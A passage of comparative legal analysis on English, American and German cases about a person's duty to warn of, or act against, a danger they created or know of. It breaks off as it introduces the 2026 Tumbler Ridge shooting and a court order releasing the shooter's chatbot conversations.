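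The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the officers had not done anything negligent that might have led Kendall to leave. The Supreme Court disagreed with that reasoning. It was enough that their arrival caused him to stop warning drivers, even if nobody told him to. The justices adopted what the textbook writers Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw call the interference principle. Under this principle, A must take reasonable steps to help B if A knows, or ought to know, that B needs help and that A has discouraged or prevented someone else from giving it. According to the official summary of *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), this was the first time the Supreme Court had accepted the principle.

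Leggatt and Burrows treated interference as a way of making matters worse and not as a true exception. They saw no material difference between turning off a sprinkler and displacing a person who would have helped. They also held that the High Court had wrongly decided *OLL v Secretary of State for Transport* (1997). In that case, the coastguard had allegedly sent a Royal Navy helicopter to search the wrong area for canoeists, and four children died. The judge had thought it absurd to make the coastguard liable for misdirecting the navy's helicopter when it would not be liable for misdirecting its own. The Supreme Court replied that the navy was a separate body, so the coastguard had arguably diverted someone else's help.

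Mrs Tindall still lost, because she could not show that the officers knew or ought to have known that Kendall had been warning other drivers. He had allegedly told the call handler that he had tried to flag down a van, but an injured man might do that to get help for himself, and most of the call was about his injuries. The court said that to the police he was "a victim, not a rescuer". The justices saw no prospect that a trial would produce better evidence after ten years and several investigations.

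This is a narrow and somewhat uncomfortable ground for rejecting the claim. The justices accepted that anyone in Kendall's position would naturally expect the police to take charge once he had told them about the ice. If so, the police could perhaps have expected their arrival to make people stop warning others. The court answered that the police had no reason to think Kendall would otherwise have warned anyone.

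The reasoning in *Tindall* is also unclear about the role of foreseeability. *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, an academic note on the case, distinguishes two readings. On the first, the police had a duty in principle because they had made the road more dangerous, but no duty on these facts because they could not have known that they had. On the second, their ignorance meant that there was no duty even in principle. The note prefers the first reading and warns that the second could lead courts to treat a more foreseeable danger as one the defendant did more to create. The first reading is closer to section 39 of the Third Restatement, which bases the duty on what the defendant did and considers foreseeability only at the breach stage, although in *Tindall* foreseeability remained part of duty.

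The justices in *Tindall* accepted Mrs Tindall's arguments about interference, but they held that the officers had never taken control of the ice, which was some distance from Kendall's car. They left open whether control over a natural hazard could ever create a duty to the public. Nicholas Bowen, who argued the case for Mrs Tindall, therefore goes too far when he writes in Doughty Street Chambers' *Tindall and another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (Respondent)* that the justices agreed with his side on all the main legal issues.

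### Woodcock and the call that nobody made

In the next case, a warning would have been much easier to give. In March 2015 Esengul Woodcock's former partner, Riza Guzelyurt, repeatedly broke his bail conditions and threatened to kill her. On the night of 18 March the police advised her to lock her doors, keep her phone charged and tell her neighbours about him. An officer stayed outside for much of the time until about 3 a.m., while others searched for Guzelyurt.

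At 7.32 the next morning a neighbour rang the emergency number to say that Guzelyurt was outside and that she thought he would attack Woodcock when Woodcock left for work at about 7.45. The neighbour did not have Woodcock's new phone number and added, "I don't really want to get involved". The call handler said that officers would go straight round, and they did. The police had Woodcock's number but did not ring her. Woodcock came out with her children and her former husband, and Guzelyurt stabbed her repeatedly. A sergeant arrived at 7.46, a minute after Woodcock's daughter called for help.

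Woodcock sued the police for failing to warn her, among other things. The trial judge dismissed the claim in 2021, finding no duty and no breach. He added that she had offered no evidence that she would have stayed indoors if she had known Guzelyurt was there. On appeal to the High Court, Ritchie (2023), in *Woodcock v The Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police*, held that the circumstances were exceptional enough to create a duty to ring her, though not to protect her physically. He also found that the police had assumed responsibility for passing on such a warning, and he sent the question of causation back to the trial judge. 5 Essex Chambers' *A duty of care to issue an Osman warning?* noted that this was probably the first time a higher court had used exceptional circumstances to impose such a duty, and that the ruling arguably conflicted with Supreme Court decisions that treat public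 authorities like private people.

The Court of Appeal reversed Ritchie's ruling in January 2025. He had distinguished *Michael* because it concerned a failure to arrest an attacker rather than a failure to warn his victim. In *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police v Esengul Woodcock*, Holroyde, Stuart-Smith and Baker (2025) held that the same general rules covered both. Foreseeing an attack does not by itself create a duty to prevent it, or even the narrower duty to warn of it. The judges also refused to widen the category of exceptional cases, because that would leave the general rule with little effect.

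None of the established exceptions helped Woodcock. The police had not promised to tell her if anyone saw Guzelyurt, and they had no more control over him than over any other suspect still at large. To rely on the interference principle, she needed evidence that the neighbour would have warned her if the call handler had answered differently, and that the police could have foreseen this. There was no evidence of either, and the neighbour's remark about not getting involved suggested that the neighbour would not have warned her.

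The judges then said that if there had been a duty, the police would have breached it by not ringing Woodcock, which they could reasonably have done. They also disagreed with the trial judge about causation, finding it an "irresistible" inference that she would have stayed indoors until the police came. These remarks do not bind later courts. Woodcock recovered nothing because the police owed her no duty, even though the judges believed that a phone call would have saved her from injury.

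The barrister Jessica Muurman points out that claims under the interference principle will be hard to prove, because a claimant has to show what somebody else would have done and may not know who that person is. Muurman also suggests that the claimant needs an explicit undertaking from the defendant, but that requirement belongs to assumption of responsibility, which *Tindall* keeps separate from interference.

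On 1 October 2025, the UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police (Respondent) v Woodcock (Appellant)* (2025) because the application raised no arguable point of law. It had already refused permission in *CJ and others (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Wiltshire Police (Respondent)* (2025), which the Court of Appeal had heard alongside Woodcock's case. In *CJ*, children whom a teenager had abused argued that a detective had made matters worse by keeping an investigation to himself and neglecting it. The Court of Appeal saw this as an omission because the abuse would have happened anyway if he had done nothing.

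### Creating a danger innocently

The police did not create the danger in either case, so these decisions do not settle what an innocent creator of a danger owes. Some older statements suggest that he owes a duty only if he was careless in creating it. The Court of Appeal in *Capital & Counties* spoke of a rescue service that "by negligence creates the danger". In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), intruders set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner, which did not know of earlier attempts to start fires there, was not liable. Lord Goff accepted that a person might be liable for what intruders did if he had negligently created a source of danger that they could foreseeably set off, for example by keeping fireworks in an unlocked shed.

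*Tindall* supports a wider duty. The police argued that they had done nothing negligent before Kendall left. Leggatt and Burrows rejected this argument. They said that if the activity "as a whole" created an unreasonable and foreseeable risk, the police would breach their duty by failing to take reasonable steps to remove it. On that reasoning, a driver whose truck stalls on a hill through no fault of his own should owe a duty to the traffic behind him, because his driving put the truck there. He would breach that duty by leaving the truck without a warning. The remark was not necessary to the decision, because the claim failed on foreseeability, but all five justices agreed with it.

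*Goldman v Hargrave* (1967) provides some indirect support. Lightning set fire to a tree on the defendant's land in Australia. He had it cut down but left it to burn itself out, and the fire spread to his neighbours' land. The Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that he should have taken reasonable steps, given his means, to put it out. If an occupier must deal with a fire that nature started, it would be odd to excuse one who started a fire by accident. Under *R v Miller*, the criminal law would not excuse him. But *Goldman* concerns duties between neighbouring landowners, and the justices in *Tindall* thought it would be a significant step to apply it to a danger on a public road.

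English law therefore probably reaches the same result as section 39 when the danger arises while the activity is still going on. English law is less clear when somebody finishes a harmless-looking act and learns only later that it was dangerous. Section 39 expressly covers him if the risk is characteristic of what he did. An English court would have to decide whether his later silence was still part of the activity. The judges in *Newton v Ellis* treated digging a hole and leaving it unlit as a single act, but the man who dug that hole knew about it from the beginning.

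## Criminal liability for leaving a danger one created

English criminal law is clearer than English civil law about what a person must do when he learns only afterwards that he has done something dangerous. Since 1983 he has had to act once he knows, and he may go to prison if he doesn't.

Most crimes combine forbidden conduct (*actus reus*) with a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). The law often defines the conduct by its result, such as a death or a damaged building, and a person can bring about some results by doing nothing. A father can kill his baby by not feeding it, just as he can by poisoning it. In *Regina v Miller*, Lord Diplock blamed the phrase *actus reus*, which suggests action, for the mistaken idea that English law never punishes a failure to act.

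A person who fails to prevent a death can be guilty of killing the victim only if he had a duty to act. Without this requirement, everyone who saw a man collapse and walked on could be guilty of killing him. The Court of Appeal explained in *Evans, R v* (2009) that criminal law, like civil law, imposes no general duty to act, but that parents and doctors have a duty because of their relationship with the victim. In *Miller*, the House of Lords had to decide whether a man could have a duty merely because he had started a fire.

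### The smouldering mattress

Miller had been sleeping in an empty house. One night he came back from drinking, lay down on his mattress, lit a cigarette and fell asleep. He woke to find the mattress smouldering. He had nothing to put it out with, so he went into the next room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire, and he was convicted of arson.

The case was difficult because Miller was asleep and had no guilty state of mind when he set fire to the mattress, and once awake he did nothing more to the house. According to the official law report, ICLR's *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983), the question was whether an unintended act and a deliberate failure to act could together make up the offence. His lawyers argued that no statute or earlier case had imposed a duty to put out a fire one had started by accident.

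Two professors had offered ways around the problem. Glanville Williams treated the whole episode as one continuing act, so Miller's state of mind when he woke up still counted. J.C. Smith thought the act had ended but left Miller with a duty to deal with its effects. Lord Diplock said both theories led to the same result. He adopted Smith's because it was easier to explain to a jury, but he preferred the word "responsibility" to "duty". He thought "duty" belonged to civil law because it suggested an obligation owed to another person, whereas a criminal statute sets out what the state will punish. Later judges have mostly kept using "duty".

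In Lord Diplock's view, the duty began when the person became aware of the risk, whether that was when he acted or later, as long as the damage was not yet complete. He then had to take whatever steps were in his power, including calling the fire brigade, so Miller's lack of water was no excuse. The prosecution did not have to show that Miller was at fault for falling asleep, because his crime lay in what he did after he woke up.

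*Miller* concerned damage to property, but the Court of Appeal later said that if another squatter had died in the fire, Miller would rightly have been convicted of manslaughter as well.

### Evans and contributing to a danger

Gemma Evans helped create the danger that killed her half-sister, Carly Townsend, aged 16. Carly had come out of custody in April 2007 after three months without access to heroin. On 2 May Evans bought heroin from a local dealer and gave some to Carly, who injected herself at their mother's home. Carly's lips turned blue and she could not respond when spoken to. Evans recognised the symptoms because paramedics had once saved her from an overdose. She and their mother were afraid of getting into trouble, so they put Carly to bed and slept in the same room, and by morning Carly had died.

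A jury convicted Carly's mother and half-sister, Evans, of gross negligence manslaughter, which requires carelessness so bad that it deserves criminal punishment. Evans received a four-year sentence, according to *Court of Appeal*, a commentary on the case by Molloy, Bettinson and Williams (2009). The mother owed Carly a duty as her parent, but the trial judge told the jury that being a half-sister was not enough to create one. He also ruled that looking after Carly that evening had not created a duty. Evans could be guilty only if she had supplied the heroin, and the jury was sure that she had.

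Evans's supply of the drug was not manslaughter, because the House of Lords had already held that a dealer does not unlawfully kill an adult who freely injects the drug. The appeal was about what Evans failed to do afterwards. The Court of Appeal held that a person who has "created or contributed to" a state of affairs must normally take reasonable steps to save the victim's life if she knows, or ought reasonably to know, that the situation has become life-threatening.

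This test is wider than *Miller*. Miller started the fire alone and knew about it, but the new test also covers people who helped to create the danger and people who should have noticed it. The case also shows that a victim's own choice does not always end the defendant's responsibility. Carly chose to inject, just as Yania chose to jump, yet Evans had to get help once she could see that Carly was dying.

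It is less certain how far the ruling extends to a dealer who sells the drug and goes home. The judges relied on the supply and on undisputed facts, including that Evans stayed all night, saw that Carly was very ill and believed herself responsible for Carly's care. In an earlier case, *R v Khan and Khan* (1998), two dealers left a young woman who was obviously very ill after taking heroin they had supplied, and found her dead the next day. The appeal court quashed their convictions because the judge had misdirected the jury, but it accepted that such a duty might exist.

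The court in *Evans* also held that the judge decides whether given facts create a duty, and the jury decides whether those facts occurred. This matters more in a criminal trial than in a civil one, because a jury that could invent a duty after a death might send someone to prison for breaking a rule that did not exist at the time.

### The warehouse fire

The Massachusetts case is closer to a failure to warn. In 1999 Thomas Levesque and Julie Barnes were living in a vacant five-storey cold-storage warehouse in Worcester. Between 4.15 and 4.30 on the afternoon of 3 December, they knocked over a lit candle during a fight. They tried to stamp out the fire, looked for their cat and dog, and left. They had a working mobile phone and passed several open shops, but did not report the fire. They went to a shopping mall and then had dinner.

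Nobody reported the fire until 6.13. The firefighters heard that there might be homeless people in the building and went in to look for them and to work out how to fight the fire. Six firefighters died.

A judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against Levesque and Barnes because he thought that people who start a fire by accident may legally walk away from it. The state's highest court reversed his decision in *Commonwealth v. Levesque*. Justice Cowin (2002) accepted that a passer-by could have kept quiet, but held that someone whose actions create a life-threatening risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it. Levesque and Barnes could not have put the fire out, but they could have given "reasonable notice of the danger they created".

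Cowin took the duty from section 321 of the Second Restatement, the forerunner of the continuing-risk rule, although her court had never expressly adopted that section in a civil case. The court therefore made a rule written for compensation claims a ground for imprisonment before it had used the rule to award damages. One would expect judges to be more cautious about imprisonment than about damages. Cowin reasoned that her court already accepted the underlying principle. In *Onofrio v. Department of Mental Health*, state employees had placed a client in a rooming house without telling the owner enough about his history, and he set fire to it. Placing him there was not careless in itself, but it created a risk that they had to warn her about.

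The defendants argued that the firefighters would have gone in anyway. This is a good objection, since an earlier call would also have brought firefighters to the building. Cowin relied on a fire investigator's evidence that the delay had let the fire spread and made it more dangerous. She thought the crew's difficulty finding their way around the building was a foreseeable part of fighting a fire. She also rejected the argument that reporting the fire would have forced the defendants to admit trespassing, because they could have raised the alarm without saying that they lived there.

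The ruling allowed the prosecution to continue but did not decide whether the defendants were guilty. To convict them, a jury would have had to find their silence reckless, not merely negligent.

### The German leather-spray case

German law punishes a person for failing to prevent a result, as if he had caused it, only if he was legally responsible for preventing it. Such a person is called a guarantor. One way to become a guarantor is to create the danger by one's earlier conduct, which German lawyers call Ingerenz. Germany also has a lesser offence that applies to anyone who fails to help in an emergency. Supporters of Ingerenz argue that the penalty for this lesser offence is too light for the person who caused the emergency.

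The best-known application is the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, about sprays for shoes and leather clothing. From late 1980 the manufacturer received reports that users had developed breathing trouble, coughs and fever. Doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs, and some patients needed intensive care. The firm changed the sprays' ingredients and went back to an earlier supplier, but the reports continued.

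On 12 May 1981 the managing directors met to discuss the injuries. The chief chemist told them that tests had found no sign that the sprays were toxic. They agreed to commission outside research and improve the warnings on the cans. They would consider a recall or a public warning only if the research found a genuine defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. More people fell ill. The firm began a recall in September 1983, after federal health authorities intervened.

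Four managers were convicted of causing bodily harm, and three of them received suspended prison sentences. In 32 of the 42 injuries behind the convictions, the can of spray had already reached the shops by the time the managers should have acted, so their crime in those cases was failing to recall it. The Bundesgerichtshof acquitted the chemist but upheld the managers' convictions, because they had created the danger by selling the sprays and so had to prevent it from causing harm.

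The firm's managers could not delay a recall until somebody identified the harmful substance. Nobody ever did, but the trial court had ruled out every other explanation for the injuries. The managers also could not rely on the health authorities' view that milder measures were enough. Better labels were useless for cans already in the shops. The court accepted that a recall might not be required if the injuries were trivial and it threatened the firm's survival, but the sprays made up only about 6 to 8 per cent of turnover.

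The criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann had argued that a manufacturer loses control of a product once it is sold and is in the same position as anyone else. The court replied that the manufacturer is the one that receives the injury reports, and that shops and customers are most likely to believe a warning from the manufacturer. This is a convincing reason for placing the duty on the manufacturer, but it depends on what the firm knows as well as on what it did.

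### Must the earlier conduct be unlawful?

Most German writers, and the courts in principle, say that earlier conduct can make someone a guarantor only if it broke a legal rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Hefendehl's lecture notes, *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)* (2023), illustrate this with two road accidents. In one, a driver within the speed limit hit a drunken pedestrian, stopped, saw nobody and drove on, although he thought he had badly injured someone. A lorry then killed the man as he lay in the road. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the driver was not a guarantor. In the other, a driver doing about 120 kilometres an hour where the limit was 100 hit a cyclist and left him bleeding to death. The driver might have hit the cyclist even at the legal speed, but the court held that he was a guarantor because he had broken the limit.

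The American continuing-risk rule would require both drivers to help. Hefendehl agrees with the result in the pedestrian's case but criticises the result in the cyclist's case. He argues that if the speeding made no difference to the collision, the driver's liability depends on chance.

The leather-spray case is even harder to reconcile with the requirement that the earlier act be unlawful. The managers had not necessarily been careless when they first sold the sprays. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the sales were unlawful even without carelessness, because the law generally forbids people to create dangers that will injure others if nobody intervenes. The sales also broke a statute on consumer goods. Hefendehl objects that a legal duty is meant to guide people when they act, so a danger discovered only later cannot make the earlier act unlawful. In his view, the court kept the requirement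 in name only.

A minority of writers would openly drop the requirement that the earlier conduct be unlawful. They argue that people generally feel responsible for harm they have caused, whether or not they broke a rule. Their opponents reply that the law should not permit an act and then use it as a ground for serious punishment. If lawful conduct were enough, they say, a man who justifiably wounded his attacker in self-defence could become the attacker's guarantor, while a bystander who did nothing would face only the lesser charge. This is a strong objection to a rule covering every lawful act, but an exception for self-defence would meet it without excusing a firm that learns its product is making people ill. Lothar Kuhlen would also place a duty on such a firm, but on the ground that selling products is a generally dangerous activity that justifies a duty from the start.

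Some writers, including Schünemann, reject Ingerenz altogether. They think that basing a duty on almost any earlier conduct violates the German constitution because it makes crimes too hard to predict.

### How criminal and civil liability differ

Criminal courts give more weight than civil courts to what the defendant knew. Miller had no responsibility until he woke up, whereas under the continuing-risk rule awareness bears only on breach. *Evans* allows a duty where the defendant merely ought to have known, but the prosecution must then prove gross negligence. German law separates the guarantor's position from his fault, much as the American rule separates duty from breach. The managers' duty predated the meeting of 12 May 1981, but the courts treated their failures as negligent before it and as intentional afterwards, because they had gone on despite knowing of the possible harm.

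Prosecutors also have to prove causation to a higher standard. The Bundesgerichtshof requires near certainty that the omitted step would have prevented the injury, and has rejected the view that a considerable reduction in the risk is enough. In the leather-spray case, this meant showing that a recall would have reached the shops in time and that they would have obeyed it. However, criminal law can punish an attempt, even on evidence that might leave a civil claimant with nothing. The driver who abandoned the cyclist was liable for attempted homicide, although it was uncertain whether prompt help would have saved him.

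A company manager can usually argue that the others would have outvoted him. The German court accepted that no manager could order the recall alone, but held that each had to do everything he reasonably could to obtain a joint decision. None had tried, and the court refused to let each rely on the others' inaction, because then nobody would be liable. In a civil case the victim can normally sue the company without proving what each manager did. English law also has an offence of corporate manslaughter, but it applies only where the organisation owed the victim a duty of care in negligence, so the limits of the civil duty also limit the offence.

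### Victims whom nobody could identify

None of these courts thought it mattered that the defendant could not have named the people in danger. Levesque and Barnes did not know which firefighters would come, and the leather sprays endangered what the Bundesgerichtshof called an indefinite number of consumers. A large number of victims is less of a concern in a criminal case, because the state brings one prosecution however many people are hurt. The German court treated the managers' failure to recall the sprays as a single offence, although many people were injured. In a civil case, each of them could have claimed damages.

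But these courts required only narrow warnings. Miller, Evans, Levesque and Barnes needed to call the emergency services. In *People v. Kazmarick*, a New York case that Cowin cited, the judge said that a man who accidentally started a fire had at the very least to alert "the probable victims", who were the occupants of one apartment building. The spray manufacturer's duty covered far more people, but they all used its product, and it could reach the remaining cans through its dealers. No court had to decide whether someone must warn the general public when there is no such channel and no emergency service can deal with the danger.

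In all of these cases, the danger had also killed or injured someone, or damaged property, before anyone was prosecuted. If Carly had survived, Evans would not have been guilty of manslaughter, however badly she had behaved. The duty arises as soon as the person knows or should know of the danger, but these offences punish a breach only if harm follows or, for an attempt, if the defendant intended harm or accepted that it would follow. They give little guidance on serious dangers that may never cause harm.

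## Warning strangers about another person's violence or misuse

When the danger is another person who intends to do harm, courts are more reluctant to hold anyone else liable, because the attacker chose to act and should bear the liability. Under section 315 of the Second Restatement, a person has no duty to control someone else's conduct to prevent injury unless they have a special relationship (a recognised tie, such as therapist and patient or jailer and prisoner) with the attacker or the victim. A claimant who cannot show such a relationship may still argue that the defendant helped to create the danger, for instance by arming or encouraging the attacker.

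### Tarasoff

In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore told the campus police, orally and by letter, that Poddar needed to be confined. Officers detained him, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter and told the staff to do nothing more to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. On 27 October Poddar went to her home and killed her.

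Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. State law protected public employees from claims that they should have confined a patient, so the remaining claim was that the defendants had failed to protect Tarasoff in other ways. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court let that claim proceed against the therapists. Justice Tobriner held that the therapists had a special relationship with their patient, Poddar, under section 315, even though they had no dealings with Tarasoff. He compared them with doctors, who already had to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. A therapist must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim if he determines, or by the standards of his profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the circumstances, he might warn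 the victim or tell the police.

The therapists argued that nobody can reliably predict violence. Tobriner answered that they only had to show ordinary professional skill, and that Moore had predicted the violence correctly. The therapists also argued that patients would stop confiding in them. Tobriner replied that California's evidence rules already lifted confidentiality when a patient was dangerous, and wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice Clark, dissenting, thought the duty would cause more violence than it prevented, because dangerous patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts. Justice Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had predicted violence, since he doubted that the profession had any standard for judging those who had not.

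The court found that the police had no duty to warn Tarasoff. They had talked to Poddar and released him, but they had no special relationship with him or with her.

The duty in *Tarasoff* does not depend on creating a hazard, because the therapists had not made Poddar dangerous. The court's first decision, in 1974, came closer to that ground. It added that a duty to warn also arose because the bungled attempt to confine Poddar might have put him off therapy and so increased the danger to Tarasoff. After a rehearing, the 1976 judgment relied on the relationship between therapist and patient and widened the duty from warning to protecting.

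Most states followed California in some form. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that only permit it, and four that have adopted neither rule. California put the duty into a statute in 1985 and limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

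### Thompson and the unnamed child

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court considered an equally clear threat against an unidentified victim. The county had custody of a young offender, known in the judgment as James F. According to the claim, it knew that he was likely to attack young children, and he had said that he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released, without saying which one. The county let him go home to his mother on temporary leave and did not tell her, the police or local parents about the threat. Within 24 hours he murdered a five-year-old boy who lived a few doors away.

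The court held that the county was not liable. The county had statutory immunity for its decision to release James because that decision was a matter of official discretion. Justice Richardson found no duty to warn because the boy was not a known, identifiable victim, but one member of a large group whom James might have attacked. Richardson also doubted that general warnings would make parents more careful, and feared that they would undermine the rehabilitation of released offenders.

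Tobriner dissented. He thought that the lack of a named victim affected what the county could reasonably do, but did not remove its duty to do something. He also thought the parents should at least have had the chance to prove that a warning to James's mother would have saved their son.

Tobriner's argument is persuasive, because the county could have telephoned one woman whose address it knew. The majority also considered the failure to warn separately from the release, though the two belong together. Twelve years earlier, in *Johnson v. State*, the court had held that California had to warn a foster mother about the homicidal tendencies of a boy it was placing in her house, because the state itself was putting her in danger. Alameda County similarly put James among the children he had threatened. But once immunity barred liability for the release, the majority treated the county as an outsider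 who merely knew of the threat. The Kansas court in *Cappier* had reasoned in much the same way when it set aside the railway accident and considered only what the employees did next.

### Informed bystanders

Many people who know about a likely attack are neither therapists nor jailers. For example, a university may let a lecturer resign after complaints of sexual abuse, then say nothing when another university hires him. Bachar (2024) argues in *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn* that the law should sometimes require such people to speak. She defines informed bystanders as individuals or organisations with credible, non-public information about harm that future victims face.

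She reads the decisions since *Tarasoff* as turning on four factors, which the judges seldom state:

- Expertise, the professional knowledge that lets someone assess the danger.
- Certainty, meaning how credible the information is about the harm and the risk that it will recur.
- Cost, or how burdensome a warning would be compared with the harm it could prevent.
- Position of power or special capacity, such as an employer's standing or a spouse's closeness to the wrongdoer.

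Courts tend to impose a duty, at least on doctors and therapists, if all of these factors are present. Bachar would drop the expertise requirement. A former employer who has investigated several complaints can tell, without training in psychology, that the next employer's staff are at risk. A person without a professional role also has no patient whose trust a warning would betray.

She would impose a legal duty to warn on an employer or a spouse who knows something, but usually not on a colleague who has heard credible reports, because that would expose too large and ill-defined a group to lawsuits. The duty would apply even if the bystander did not know which individual was in danger, which conflicts with *Thompson*. Courts could reach her result by reversing the general rule, so that people must warn unless there is a good reason not to. They could also keep the rule and treat the informed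 bystander's connection with the wrongdoer or the victim as a special relationship. She concedes that the law of defamation and privacy weighs against such a duty, and suggests that legislators might fund a warning system modelled on the national database of malpractice settlements.

The proposal works best for repeated abuse, where the bystander reports something that has already happened. It is less convincing for threats. In *Tarasoff*, the court answered the worry about false alarms by relying on professional standards, which a bystander without expertise doesn't have. The bystander's certainty would have to be the only safeguard against false alarms, and people who read a violent message are often far from certain what it means.

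### Section 19 and negligent enabling

Some defendants not only knew about the danger but also gave the wrongdoer something he used, or a reason to act. Under section 19 of the Third Restatement, such conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. If Owen hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing Duncan is very drunk, and Duncan runs over Petra, Owen was careless towards Petra.

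Goldberg and Zipursky, in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009), accept that example but object to how the section works in combination with two others. One is section 34, which concerns proximate cause. If an engineer carelessly fails to sound his train's horn and a careless motorist then pushes a stopped car onto the track, the engineer might have escaped liability under an older approach because the motorist's wrong came later. Under section 34 he is liable if the collision was among the risks that made his silence careless, and a jury divides the damages between him and the motorist. The section applies the same test to deliberate crimes. If a murderous engineer runs down a car that has stalled on the track because of a manufacturing defect, the car's maker escapes liability because nobody could have expected the crime, just as it would if a sinkhole had unexpectedly swallowed the car.

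The other is section 37, under which the no-duty rule protects only people who played no part in creating the risk. Together, the three sections require anyone whose act foreseeably makes another person's wrongdoing more likely to take reasonable care against it, and leave the rest mostly to a jury. Goldberg and Zipursky call this liability for negligent enabling, borrowing from an essay by Robert Rabin, and give uncomfortable examples. A man who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable to the person his friend hits. A woman who meets a date in a bar where her violent ex-boyfriend sometimes drinks could be liable if the ex-boyfriend beats up her date. A fertiliser company that knows terrorists can turn its product into a bomb could be liable to everyone the bomb injures.

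American courts have rejected claims much like all three. An Illinois court dismissed a claim against a co-signer, an Iowa court ruled for a woman whose ex-boyfriend attacked her companion, and a federal appeal court threw out a suit against fertiliser manufacturers over a terrorist bombing. Goldberg and Zipursky therefore conclude that the Restatement's drafters were recommending a rule while claiming to describe one. They say that courts hold remote wrongdoers liable only on limited grounds, not simply because the harm was foreseeable. The drafters worried that judges would use such limits to take cases away from juries, but Goldberg and Zipursky point out that nobody had systematically studied this problem.

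The drafters have a partial answer, because section 7 lets a court deny a duty for a whole class of cases. A court could use it to protect co-signers, but it would still need a principle for distinguishing the co-signer from Owen. Foreseeability can't be that principle if both knew how their friend drove.

### When supplying the means creates the risk

The California Supreme Court had found a clear case of creating the risk in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience sent a disc jockey around in a conspicuous red car, broadcast where he was heading and gave cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him along a freeway at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced Ronald Weirum's car onto the central divide, where it overturned and killed him. The jury awarded his wife and children $300,000.

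The station's owner argued that it had no duty to control anyone because it had no special relationship with the drivers or with Weirum. The court replied that section 315 was irrelevant because it protects people who fail to step in, whereas the station had created the risk by rewarding its listeners for getting there first. The drivers' recklessness was no defence, because it was what made the contest dangerous. Freedom of speech was no defence either, because a person can injure someone with words as well as acts.

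The gun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) were much further from the crime. Relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns had sued dozens of manufacturers for selling their guns carelessly, through dealers who supplied criminals. A federal jury awarded damages against three of them to Steven Fox, whom a friend had shot and disabled, and to his mother, although nobody had found the gun. The federal appeal court asked New York's highest court whether manufacturers owed such victims a duty, and the New York judges answered that they did not. A gun passed through distributors, dealers and often several owners before reaching the shooter, and the manufacturers had no relationship with the shooter that would let them stop him. The judges also worried about the enormous number of potential claimants. They left open the possibility of a duty if claimants in a future case could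 show that particular dealers supplied a disproportionate share of illegal guns.

Selling information can also create a hazard. In 1999 Docusearch, an internet company, sold Liam Youens the address where Amy Boyer worked, and he drove there and shot her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that an information broker must take reasonable care towards the person whose details it sells, because stalking and identity theft are sufficiently foreseeable. Bachar correctly cites the decision as based partly on the general duty of care, since Docusearch had told the killer where to go and so was more than a bystander with useful knowledge.

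By Stapleton's definition, the radio station, the gun makers and Docusearch all created risks, since each did something that left other people in more danger. The results are easier to explain by looking at what each defendant contributed to the particular crime. RKO gave its listeners a motive to drive recklessly, and its disc jockey had previously noticed cars following him from stop to stop. Docusearch gave a customer information about one woman. The gun makers supplied an object to a market and knew only that some buyers would misuse it. On this view, supplying the means creates a risk in the legal sense if the supplier knows something particular about the user or the target, or encourages the misuse. Knowing generally that some users are dangerous is usually not enough. This test explains the case of Owen and his car keys, but not that of the co-signer, who knew about his friend's temper.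 The co-signer's case probably also depends on the fact that a loan does very little to cause a crash.

The test also does not cover a supplier who learns these facts only after the supply. Suppose a shop lawfully sells a rifle, and the next day the buyer phones to ask which ammunition to use to kill his wife. The sale was blameless, but a shooting is a characteristic risk of selling rifles, so the continuing-risk rule in section 39 arguably requires the shop to call the police. *Hamilton* does not settle the point, because the manufacturers there knew nothing about the individual killers.

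California's courts now have to fit these questions into the framework of *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three athletes who said their coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. They argued that the factors judges had weighed in earlier California cases to decide duty, including foreseeability, moral blame and the burden on the defendant, could create a duty to protect even without a special relationship. The California Supreme Court held that a claimant must first show a special relationship or something else that creates a duty to act, such as the defendant's having increased the risk. The factors can then only limit that duty. The claim against the Olympic Committee failed because the Committee had no special relationship with the coach or the athletes. The claim against the governing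 body, which could have barred the coach, went ahead.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most important current test of these rules involves a chatbot. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that six of the eight dead were children.

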